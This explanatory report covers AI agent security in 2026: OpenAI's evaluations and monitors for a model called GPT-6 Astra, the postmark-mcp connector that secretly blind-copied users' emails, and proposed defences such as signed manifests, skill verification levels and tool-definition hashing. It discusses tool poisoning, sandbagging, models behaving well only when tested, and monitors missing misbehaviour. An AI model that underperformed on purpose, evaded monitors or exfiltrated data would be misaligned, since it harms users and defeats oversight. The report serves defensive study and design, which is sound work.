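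These scenarios are artificial, so OpenAI also tested Astra by replaying more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence because the tasks came from ordinary use, but it does not show how well such replays predict behaviour.

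In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection through documents and other outside content, the model's success rate in resisting attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, or from roughly one failure in 27 to one in 480. This improvement matters to companies that build agents, such as the one with the invoice agent. However, OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers of the same general kind as those in the test, and human attackers may use different methods.

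The safeguards can also interrupt harmless work. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions after release and stops activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. When another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops. An invoice agent could therefore stop after sending a refund but before recording it, and the next run might pay the customer again. Its developer should test for that before moving to Astra.

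### Reviews before staff use and release

Astra's abilities also made it risky to use within OpenAI. The company therefore introduced a blocking alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. Staff cannot use a model as a coding agent until it passes, and then only a restricted group gets it at first. OpenAI also encrypted the saved versions of Astra and paused internal work that did not comply. A model that passes the evaluation can still misbehave, and OpenAI has had to pause a model in internal use because its tests had missed failures.

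By November the company had turned these measures into a general procedure. Under the policy OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. During research, models train without an internet connection. *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (2026), from the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that monitors automatically stop the job if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and that the system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

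A single review at the end would catch some dangers too late. If the company tests a model before staff use it and finds that the model ignores limits, it can correct the training before thousands of people depend on the model.

For training runs, OpenAI wants to go further and write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. A safety case for an offline training run might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time, and support each claim with test results. A reviewer can challenge the weakest claim, which is difficult with a long list of scores.

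OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases. New abilities emerge as models grow, so a safety argument that held for one model may fail for the next. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run training, and how to investigate misbehaviour.

### The rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The two other leading American laboratories, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by the nonprofit model evaluator METR, found that both companies and OpenAI set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were inadequate. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews the safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. For advanced abilities in AI research, the review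 also covers large-scale internal use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied stronger safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and gave up its promise to hold back models unilaterally if safeguards were not ready. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly discloses the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. All three companies revise their policies, so these differences may not last.

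### How much the threshold can be trusted

Reasonable people can disagree about how many systems count as "many" under the Critical threshold and how well protected a target must be to count as "hardened". A fixed number would look more objective, as in Eslamimehr's formula, which requires a measured risk to stay below a set bound.

OpenAI's defence is that it should look at all the evidence, because any one test can mislead. On ExploitBench, for example, nobody could tell how much of Astra's perfect score came from memory. In August the loose wording also made it easier for OpenAI to act early, because it did not have to wait for a particular score before pausing work.

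This defence is weaker for the safeguards. *Path to Astra* reports the refusal rate of 91.5% but gives no minimum rate required for release, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the model at 80%. The company could keep its broad definition of a dangerous ability and still publish, before testing, the results its safeguards must achieve.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The framework calls for test methods that overcome sandbagging, or for a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. Sandbagging was hardly a problem in assessing Astra's hacking skills, because the model did well enough to be rated Critical anyway.

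The tests of its behaviour are more vulnerable. A model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, so a score of zero on the shortcut test doesn't establish that Astra avoids shortcuts outside tests. OpenAI has also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, so flags on the replayed coding tasks may have fallen partly because monitors missed more misbehaviour.

OpenAI therefore combines several methods. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which people or other models search for bad behaviour. Recognising and passing all of these would be harder for a model than passing one kind of test, but OpenAI still runs most of them itself.

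The most serious objection is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged its own safeguards and earns money from the release. Its Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, and other company leaders can overrule it.

The board committee provides some independence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, acknowledges that the committee can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice. OpenAI also invites outside testers, and argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that they help catch its blind spots. In July 2026, before the Astra decision, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment among the companies it graded, partly because OpenAI worked with a variety of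 outside testers, though Anthropic had the highest overall grade.

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and testers cannot examine those by prompting a model. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

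In November OpenAI agreed to a limited version of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first embedded assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Transluce is reviewing whether the company's alignment tests capture problems such as deception.

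Several researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, noted that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

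In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that Altman has not yet fulfilled the promise he made in response to a similar one from Anthropic.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* illustrate how independent an embedded assessment can be. Transluce takes no payment, controls the text of its report and will list the access it asked for and did not get. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can take disputes to the board's safety committee but cannot stop a release.

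Transluce also cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Those findings go to the board committee instead, even if Transluce discovers a serious problem in the next Astra while it is still in internal use.

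## A connector that turned malicious after approval: postmark-mcp

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards, but other companies choose which connectors to attach to the model. A bad connector can do harm even when the model behaves as intended. In September 2025, the developer of an email connector called postmark-mcp released an update that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The connector still reported success, and agents using it continued to write ordinary emails.

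### What a connector exposes to an agent

An MCP connector is a program called an MCP server. As Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design*, the server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the inputs it accepts. An email server might offer `send_email`, with the description "sends an email to a customer" and fields for the address, subject and text. The model reads the description, decides to use the tool and fills in the fields. Code written by the server's developer then sends the email and returns a result, such as "sent".

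The model receives a tool's description and its result, but not the code that runs in between. It also treats the description as trustworthy, so an attacker can hide instructions to the model there, which is called tool poisoning. The postmark-mcp developer didn't need tool poisoning, because the theft happened in the code.

Some servers are packages that a company installs on its own machines, often from npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages. They run under the user's account and can read any file the user can. Other servers run on a remote machine, and the company has only a web address for them, so it can't hash their files as it can with a local server.

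### One added line

The security company Koi published the first report, Dardikman's *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (2025), on 25 September. Koi's monitoring software had flagged a change in version 1.0.16. On line 231, the developer had added a BCC, a blind copy that an email's other recipients cannot see. Koi found nothing wrong with versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15.

Postmark, an email delivery company, kept the code for its own server on GitHub. The developer had copied that code and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident.

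The release dates suggest that postmark-mcp turned malicious sooner than Koi's account implies. Koi described a tool that becomes part of a team's daily work and then turns malicious. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, so users had only two days to come to trust the clean versions. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, while Koi reports 1,500 a week. The two figures are compatible because the package had been on npm for about ten days when Koi reported it.

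The damage is much less certain. Koi guessed that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi counted each of those downloads as a separate organisation, although one company can download a package many times.

Koi contacted the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. That stopped new downloads but left the code running wherever it was already installed. Koi advised users to remove the package, replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email, and search their mail logs for the outside address.

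### What each check would have caught

Much depends on when a company installed the connector. The table compares a company already using version 1.0.15 with one that first installed the connector on 18 September.

| Check | Already using 1.0.15 | New user on 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity, confirmed with Postmark | Caught before the first installation | Caught |
| Pinned version | Safe until someone approves the update | Missed |
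| Hash of the code | Safe until someone approves the new hash | Missed |
| Manifest signed by the publisher | Missed | Missed |
| Transparency log | Release recorded but not stopped | Release recorded but not stopped |
| Review of every version before use | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| List of permitted network destinations | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Limit on who may receive each email | Caught | Caught |

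Checking the publisher would have been the easiest protection. Anyone who looked in Postmark's documentation would have found that the package wasn't there. The check has to involve Postmark itself, because a program that only confirmed that version 1.0.16 came from the same account as version 1.0.15 would have accepted the update.

Even a proper identity check fails if an attacker gets into the real company's systems. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, lists three bad versions of a connector published under the genuine name of Postman, a software company unrelated to Postmark. It links them to the Shai-Hulud attacks on well-known npm packages.

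Pinning fixes the exact version an agent uses, and a hash confirms that version's contents haven't changed. Either would have kept an existing user on 1.0.15. A new user on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version and recorded its hash as the approved one. The clean versions were current for only two of the ten days, so many users were probably in this position.

A publisher's signature would have added little protection, since the developer could have signed version 1.0.16 like all the others. A manifest listing only the tools' names, descriptions and inputs would also have matched the approved version's, because the BCC line was the only change.

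A signature from the company's own reviewer is more useful because it covers only the version they reviewed. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that the software running an agent check a signed document naming the server, its publisher and its version before admitting the server. Public MCP servers do not publish such documents yet, so for now the proposal relies on documents signed on the user's side.

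A transparency log, such as Sigstore's, would have recorded when version 1.0.16 appeared and kept its hash after the developer deleted the package. The hash helps investigators identify infected machines.

Reviewing the update would probably have caught the malicious change, which was unusually easy to spot because it was one new line containing an unfamiliar email address. A tired reviewer could miss the same line in a large update, or in one whose author had disguised the code.

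Limits on outgoing traffic probably would not have stopped this data theft. According to ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* page, the package used Postmark's official software library. A BCC is a field on the message itself, so the copies most likely left through Postmark's own service, which the connector had to reach to work.

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, measured this weakness with 91 malicious variants of their own. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's machine and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted destination. Their alternative runs each tool call in fresh copies of the program, each holding only the data its destination is allowed to see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs against this design, while the other set-ups they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Even this design might not have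 stopped postmark-mcp, because Postmark was entitled to see the emails and the design does not cover harmful commands sent to a permitted destination.

The company could instead have set its mail system to reject any recipient the agent hadn't named. This rule applies to the message itself, so it works no matter who wrote the connector or when its code changed.

### Signing every tool call

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, use "manifest" for something other than a list of files. Each manifest describes one request to use a tool. When an agent asks to email an invoice, the request goes through six steps:

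1. **Creation.** A program turns the request into a manifest M = (Mᵤ, Mₘ, τ). Mᵤ holds what the user can see, such as the task. Mₘ holds the tool, its inputs and its permitted scope, and τ is the time of the request.
2. **Policy check and signing.** The program writes the manifest in a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same hash, and tests it against rules r₁ to rₖ. The manifest passes only if C(M) = r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ … ∧ rₖ is true, meaning that every rule holds. A separate signing module then signs the hash with a key the model cannot reach.
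3. **Verification.** Another check confirms the signature before the tool runs.
4. **Logging.** The system adds the manifest to a log built as a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which altering any old entry changes the hash at the top. In a log of 50,000 entries, an auditor needs only about 16 hashes to confirm that one of them is present.
5. **Audit export.** An outside auditor receives the top hash, a hash of the tool's output and the time taken.
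6. **Measurement.** The system records delays and failures.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested the design with three language models and batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic requests. In four additional scenarios with deliberate violations, the system rejected 99.2% of expired requests replayed in a healthcare setting, 98.7% of requests for excessive access in finance, 99.4% of requests with altered tool names in document search, and 98.9% of requests with hidden changes in a multi-agent system. Verification took between 3.8 and 4.8 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

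They then removed one component at a time:

| Version of the system | Invalid requests accepted | Replayed requests detected | Completeness of audit records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Without signing | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Without the time check | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| Without the log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| Without the standard form | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

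Without the time check, an attacker who had captured an approved refund order could send it again, because an old request can still have a valid signature.

However, about 20% of verifications failed at every batch size. Jamshidi and colleagues name delays in propagating signing-key revocations as a major cause. If many of the failed requests were legitimate, the invoice company would soon be tempted to switch the check off. The paper's list of settings also has placeholders instead of the number of runs and the exact signature scheme, so nobody could repeat the tests precisely.

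The system designed by Jamshidi and colleagues would have approved every email sent through postmark-mcp. The agent's request to write to one customer was valid, so the system would have signed and logged it. The connector added the second recipient afterwards. Jamshidi and colleagues leave software supply-chain attacks out of scope, and their design is better suited to stopping someone who alters a request on its way to a trustworthy connector.

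The log could still have helped detect the theft. It would show the recipient the agent specified, and the mail provider's records would show everyone who received the message. A program that compared the two could have raised an alarm after the first stolen email.

### What registries and directories check in 2026

The official MCP Registry mainly checks names. Publishers must use a GitHub account or a web domain to prove that they control the name they list under. The registry stores only a description and a link, while the code stays on npm or a similar site. For npm packages, MCP Registry's *Package Types* also requires the package to contain the same server name as the listing.

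These rules make it hard to list a server under Postmark's web domain, but they would not have kept postmark-mcp out, because the developer could have listed it under a personal GitHub name. Under the MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They rely largely on package sites and other directories for closer checks.

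Anthropic requires more of connectors in the directory for its Claude models. *Connector review criteria* says a connector must use separate tools for reading and changing data, and its descriptions must match what the tools do and contain no hidden instructions. It may call only its maker's own service or one it legitimately passes requests to. Anthropic also requires a test account with sample data, and reviews connectors before and after listing them.

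Anthropic scans each submitted connector automatically and lists it with a "Community" label by default. It selects some of the most useful connectors for a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers try every tool.

The rule on service ownership should have excluded postmark-mcp, provided someone checked who owned Postmark. But the connector might well have passed the functional test. A reviewer who sent a test email would see it arrive, and would find the extra recipient only by inspecting the full list of recipients.

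Anthropic normally keeps connectors that transfer money out of this directory, so the invoice company would have to find its most dangerous connector, the one for refunds, elsewhere and review it without Anthropic's help.

### How often deployed connectors change

Postmark-mcp was malicious, but connectors also change often for ordinary reasons. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole MCP Registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. Many of these were probably harmless, since rewriting a description counts as a silent change.

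The more worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, so an approval could be out of date the same day.

These figures miss some changes because the registry does not record tool definitions or what the code does. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that the software running an agent does not warn users when a tool's definition changes.

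*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest version. Over twelve weeks, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

Most of the security problems researchers find come from carelessness. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and estimated, after correcting for false alarms, that about 7.6% had a serious weakness, usually network access without proper access control. The scan found no obvious tool poisoning, though it could not have recognised well-disguised instructions. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, but servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious finding, perhaps because their developers are less careful in general.

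Padilla tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of those servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling who may connect.

### Pinning and security fixes

These flaws are an argument against pinning, because a company that refuses updates in case the next one is malicious also keeps every known vulnerability in its current version. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 published vulnerabilities in MCP software, most of high or critical severity. Many let an attacker run commands or read files. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities across 45 servers. Careless developers are much more common than malicious ones, so a company that pinned a connector and forgot about it could easily end up less safe.

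Kraishan still recommends pinning and warning the user whenever something differs. This kind of pinning delays an update only until someone has checked it, and a program can do much of the checking.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues built such a program in *ProbeID* (2026). When a company approves a connector, the program stores the connector's answers to a set of test requests. Later it sends a secret selection of the same requests and compares the new answers with the stored ones. In one experiment with substituted tools, 64 test requests were enough for the program to refuse every substitute whose changed behaviour the stored tests could reveal. Two substitutes always passed because they differed only in ways that no stored test covered. In a trial with a working agent, the check reduced the number of tasks that used corrupted data from 15 to 9 out of 16.

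Chen and colleagues also re-tested 59 real tools over eleven weeks without changing their pinned versions. Seven gave different responses anyway, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. A pinned connector may still depend on other packages or outside services that nobody has pinned.

The program can't detect theft that leaves the answers unchanged, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Postmark-mcp returned a success message with or without the hidden copy, so it would have passed. A re-test of an email connector has to examine the emails it sends. The company could run the old and new versions in a sandbox with a dummy mail service, send the same messages through both, and compare the recipients. Version 1.0.15 would have sent each message to one recipient and version 1.0.16 to two. The test takes minutes, so it need not delay an urgent fix. It would miss code that stays inactive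 until a certain date, which is a reason to keep the limit on recipients as well.

Some companies might prefer to delay updates and let others discover any problems. Koi's report came eight days after the malicious release, so a one-week delay would have been just too short and a two-week delay long enough. But two weeks is a long time to leave a critical flaw open, so it seems more sensible to read and test urgent security fixes on the day they appear and let routine updates wait.

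The company also has to decide which connectors to re-check. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry descriptions for 89 days, found that concentrating on the connectors that have changed most in the past misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and regularly checking all the connectors. Regular checks matter most for remote connectors, which the company cannot pin.

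## Skills that must be verified before an agent may act without asking

Re-testing a connector shows whether it still does what the company approved, but the company must also decide which actions the agent may take without asking. If a person has to approve every refund, the agent saves little work and the approver may soon stop reading the requests, but with no approval at all, one bad instruction can send money to a stranger. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a permission gate that requires fewer approvals as the evidence about a skill improves. Unlike the threshold that delayed GPT-6 Astra, this gate does not depend on how capable the model is.

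A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of job. *SkillScope* (2026) describes how an agent picks a skill from a short description, loads the full instructions, and then runs any scripts they call for. The invoice company might install a refund skill that contains its refund policy and a script for finding earlier refunds. Skills normally run with whatever access the agent already has, so even a bad one can use the payment connector.

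Metere therefore treats every skill as untrusted code until someone verifies it. Each skill has a signed manifest that lists the actions the skill may take, its version, its signer and its verification level. The refund skill's manifest might list reading invoices, refunding customers and marking invoices as refunded. Signing a manifest never raises the skill's verification level by itself.

### Four verification levels

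The gate treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. An action is reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself, for example by rolling back a database change. Sending an email is irreversible because the software cannot recall it, and so is issuing a refund, because getting the money back requires someone else's cooperation.

Reversible actions need no approval at any level. They go through a buffer, which either saves the change or discards it. The table shows what happens to irreversible actions.

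| Level | Evidence | Action listed in the manifest | Action not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person must approve it | A person must approve it |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its manifest | The gate approves and logs it | The request goes to the normal approval process, which may involve a person |
| Tested | The attestation, plus a trial with destructive agents in which the log matched what happened | As for Declared, but software also compares the log with real changes between rounds and ends the session if they differ | As for Declared |
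| Formal | A computer-checkable proof that the skill stays within its manifest | As for Tested | As for Declared |

Metere is inconsistent about unlisted actions. The gate policy sends them for approval, as in the table, but in another passage the gate denies them outright. Denial seems better for payments, since a busy approver may well let an unexpected payment through.

Skills no longer need routine human approval once they reach Declared. The refund skill could therefore pay customers unattended after only one reviewer had vouched for it. Reaching Tested would add a check but remove no further approvals. Dropping approval at Declared is probably the weakest step in the scheme. A cautious company would require Tested before letting any skill move money.

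Staff set the level before a session starts, and the agent cannot raise it. The agent also needs approval to edit a loaded skill, and the edited skill must pass verification again before the next session. Metere prefers fixed levels to a sliding trust score because an agent might gradually argue its score up.

The approval step needs testing too. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends two automated tests. One checks that the agent stops before acting, and the other resumes the task with a simulated approval or rejection. If the agent issues a refund after a rejection, for example, the approval step has failed. An agent also must not get around a refusal by using a different tool. Song presents this as an engineering method and reports no controlled experiment on it.

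### Comparing the log with what happened

To reach Tested, a skill must satisfy Metere's biconditional criterion. Every real change must match an approved action in the log, and every action logged as completed must match a real change.

Let D be the changes observed in the outside systems, and S the actions that the log records as approved and successfully carried out. The function π keeps only the operation and the target of each entry. The criterion is then:

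π(D) = π(S)

Both sides are multisets, in which order does not matter but repeats count. Two refunds to the same customer therefore cannot match a single log entry.

Suppose three things happen while the invoice agent handles a complaint from a customer called Ana:

- The agent refunds Ana $120. The manifest lists refunds, so the gate approves and logs the action.
- A script in the skill pays a stranger $80 by contacting the payment provider directly. The manifest does not list this payment, and the script bypasses the gate.
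- The agent marks Ana's invoice as refunded, which the manifest allows. The log records a success, but the accounting system never saves the change.

| Action | Observed (D) | Logged as done (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to Ana | Yes | Yes |
| Payment to the stranger | Yes | No |
| Update to Ana's invoice | No | Yes |

π(D) = {(refund, Ana), (pay, stranger)}

π(S) = {(refund, Ana), (mark refunded, Ana's invoice)}

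The log fails because matching the actions one by one reveals the hidden payment and the missing update. Counting the actions would have revealed neither, since each side has two entries.

The manifest does not appear in the formula. If a hurried employee had approved the payment to the stranger, the payment would be in both D and S, and the log would pass. An action that the manifest lists but the agent never attempts is in neither, so the criterion cannot show that a manifest is too broad.

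Metere acknowledges other gaps. If the gate approves a refund of $120 and $1,200 goes out, the criterion misses the error because both sides of the comparison still contain (refund, Ana). The invoice company could fix this by including the amount in the comparison. The criterion also misses an agent that reads customer records and leaks them without changing anything. It works after the fact, so ending the session may prevent the next bad payment, but the stranger already has the $80.

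The definition also needs a small correction, because S contains only irreversible actions and a saved reversible change would appear in D with no match in S. A company would have to leave such changes out of D or add them to S.

Metere tested the criterion in 27,000 simulated runs with up to 200 files and eight agents. Of these, 5,400 had no faults, and the rest each had one planted fault: an action outside the gate, a false log entry, an approved action that silently failed, or an action on the wrong target. The check passed every clean run and caught every fault. Comparing two accurate lists should produce this result, so it mostly shows that the code works. In practice, the hard part is getting an accurate D, especially from systems the company does not run, such as the payment provider's.

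In another experiment, models from ten families produced 9,724 requests, about half of them intended as attacks. Metere's open-source software blocked 76.3% of the attacks and no legitimate requests. Adding a behaviour monitor raised the share of attacks blocked to 80.2%, with false alarms on 0.6% of legitimate requests. Metere reports that the missed attacks were failed attempts, such as refusals and garbled output, and that the software caught every properly formed attack.

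Neither experiment measured whether verification reduces the number of approvals or keeps approvers alert. These expected benefits are the main reason for having the levels, but so far only argument supports them.

### Proving that a skill stays within its manifest

When Metere proposed the four levels, no method existed for reaching the Formal level. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) provides one. It handles scripts and the model separately, because a program can determine what a script might do but cannot predict a model's output.

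First, an analysis of the scripts lists every action they could take. A check at the gate then rejects any tool call outside the manifest, whatever the model produces. Finally, a program searches for any sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that would leave the log inconsistent with the outside world.

Metere tried this on a skill that downloads and summarises web pages. Its manifest listed two actions, but the analysis found that the script also saved files, which a human review had missed. Once the manifest included saving files, the search found no violation in sessions of up to 100 actions.

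The proof is only as reliable as the analysis of the scripts. The released software's default analyser looks for known patterns in the code, so it could miss a well-disguised command, but a more thorough analyser can replace it. One worked example is also little evidence of how the method would handle skills from public marketplaces. A proof that a skill stays within its manifest gives little protection if the manifest allows payments of any size to anyone.

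### When a tool definition changes

Suppose the refund tool accepts only an invoice number and always repays the original card. An update then adds an optional field for a different bank account. The tool's name and the agent's login stay the same, but the agent can now pay anyone. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this silent capability escalation. It can also happen when an agent picks up a new tool, such as a web browser from a plugin marketplace.

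Zhou's solution is to tie the agent's credentials to a hash of all its tool definitions:

H = SHA-256(identifier, version, content hash and permissions of every tool)

The software recomputes H when the agent requests access, and allows access only if the result equals the approved value. The new bank account field changes H, so the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new definition. H excludes conversations and user preferences, so ordinary work does not trigger a new approval.

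The content hash covers the code of an open-source tool but only the public description of a closed-source one, so the provider of a closed-source tool can change its code without changing the hash.

Frequent updates are the other difficulty. Zhou estimates that ten tools updated weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and considers this negligible because each takes less than 100 microseconds. But if a person reads every change, that is ten reviews a week. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions and renewing certificates automatically, which loses much of the benefit of forcing a new approval. Song would instead fix the tool definitions in the release manifest, so that a changed definition arrives only with a new, tested release. Song's approach seems better for tools that move money.

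Zhou tested the design on a group of five agents that made real calls to Claude models. The design detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool and a tool with replaced code. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs and added about 10 milliseconds to a task that took a minute. Zhou tested nine further attacks only as small pieces of code and acknowledges that those tests show the algorithm is correct but don't show that it resists real attackers.

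### How repeatable nine models were

Someone could also replace the agent's model without changing its tools. Zhou proposes to detect this by sending the same input to the declared model again and comparing the answers. This works only if a model gives much the same answer to the same input each time, so Zhou measured how similar repeated answers were for nine models from seven providers.

Each model received 100 prompts, each repeated ten times. The prompts covered six types of task, and the temperature, which controls random variation, was zero. The paper reports 5,400 calls, but this design implies 9,000, so part of the description must be wrong.

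The main measure, CharMatch, is the number of positions where two answers have the same character, divided by the length of the longer answer. An extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it, so two answers with the same meaning can score very low.

| Model | Average match between its own answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
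| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Answers from different models matched at 0.114 on average, and the best cut-off for telling a repeat from a substitute was 0.146. Haiku scored far above that cut-off. Kimi's average was barely above it and its scores varied widely, so the check would probably mistake many genuine Kimi answers for another model's.

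In a separate test, Zhou trained hidden faults into three small open models, and repeated requests exposed the altered versions at least 90% of the time in every configuration. Zhou expects subtler alterations to be harder to find.

Newer models have replaced most of the nine tested, so the wide spread in scores matters more than any single score. The study also measured only whether the text repeats, so a model that issues the same wrong refund every time would get a perfect score.

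### Frequent approvals or broad permissions

If the invoice agent makes 400 refunds a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each, the checks take three hours and twenty minutes. Few people would still be reading carefully by the end. Metere argues that overloaded approvers accept everything, but offers no measurements. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checks can become routine and that reviewers may start to defer to the agent. It suggests rotating approvers and giving them practice cases with known answers. A company could find out how many wrong refunds its staff catch by adding a few to the queue.

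Without verification, an agent has to trust the skill's manifest, and the available evidence suggests that manifests are often inaccurate. The common skill format has an optional field for tools that a skill may use without asking. In at least one major agent, this field removes approval prompts for the listed tools but does not block any others. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 with readable metadata, only 770 used the field. Only 22% of those declarations matched the skill, while 59% left out something it could do and 39% listed something it did not need, with some doing both.

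Listing an unnecessary tool is worse than leaving one out, because it removes the approval prompt, whereas an omission misleads a reviewer but keeps the prompt. The figures are approximate because Pandey and colleagues used their own company's scanner, which uses a language model to infer what each skill can do and which nobody outside the company evaluated. Still, a company should check a skill author's list of tools before accepting it.

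Metere accepts an overly long manifest because the extra permissions are visible and someone can later compare them with what the skill used. This is reasonable if the gate still requires approval, but from Declared upwards it no longer does. If the refund skill's manifest simply allows payments, the agent could send $5,000 to the wrong supplier without anyone's approval, and the log would still pass the biconditional criterion.

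A permission can also be appropriate for a skill but too broad for a particular task, which *SkillScope* calls task-conditioned over-privilege. The refund skill needs the payment tool to settle a complaint, but not to summarise one. Permission to run shell commands is especially broad. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half of the skills could run them, and point out that even an accurate list of tools cannot limit what a skill does through a shell.

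*SkillGuard* (2026) borrows from Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs. It combines a skill's manifest with default permissions for the workspace and controls actions while the agent runs. Its permissions describe kinds of behaviour instead of particular tools, so the same manifest can work in agents whose tools have different names.

For a single payment, an overly broad permission is more dangerous than a tired approver, who might at least notice something odd. But a reviewer can spend an hour on each version of a manifest, far longer than anyone can spend on each refund, so it makes sense to put most of the human effort into writing narrow permissions. The refund skill might be allowed to repay only the original card, up to the invoice total, with approval required above $200 and a daily limit on total refunds. If 20 of the 400 refunds exceed $200, approvals take ten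 minutes a day.

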